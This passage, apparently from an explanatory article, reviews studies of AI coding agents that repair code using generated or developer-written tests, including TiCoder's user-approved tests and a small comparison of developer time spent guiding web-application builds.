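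Another result from the same study is less affected by this problem. When the system used generated tests, it solved 93.3% of the issues for which all of them were valid. These may have been the easier issues, but the result suggests that finding the right expected behaviour is often harder than writing code to produce it.

Tao and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation, because the developers' tests that guided the repair were also used in the final grading. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment is closest to an ordinary retry. Their agents had already submitted wrong code, and tests from the projects' developers had exposed it. Even when the agents knew which test had failed, one repair attempt left at least half of the failures unfixed.

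People can also approve tests instead of writing them. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier system, TiCoder, in which a model proposes tests and the user confirms them before the model writes the code. After five such exchanges, the share of benchmark problems solved on the first try had risen by 46 percentage points. A program that gave ideal answers stood in for the user, so a busy shop owner would probably see a smaller gain.

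Liang and colleagues also asked three professional developers to build web applications with and without their testing system. With it, the developers revised the proposed tests at the start and gave no further instructions. Without it, they stepped in three times on average and spent 4.7 minutes testing the application and explaining what was wrong. The comparison left out the time spent revising the tests, which is when a person would have to notice that €48 should be €53.
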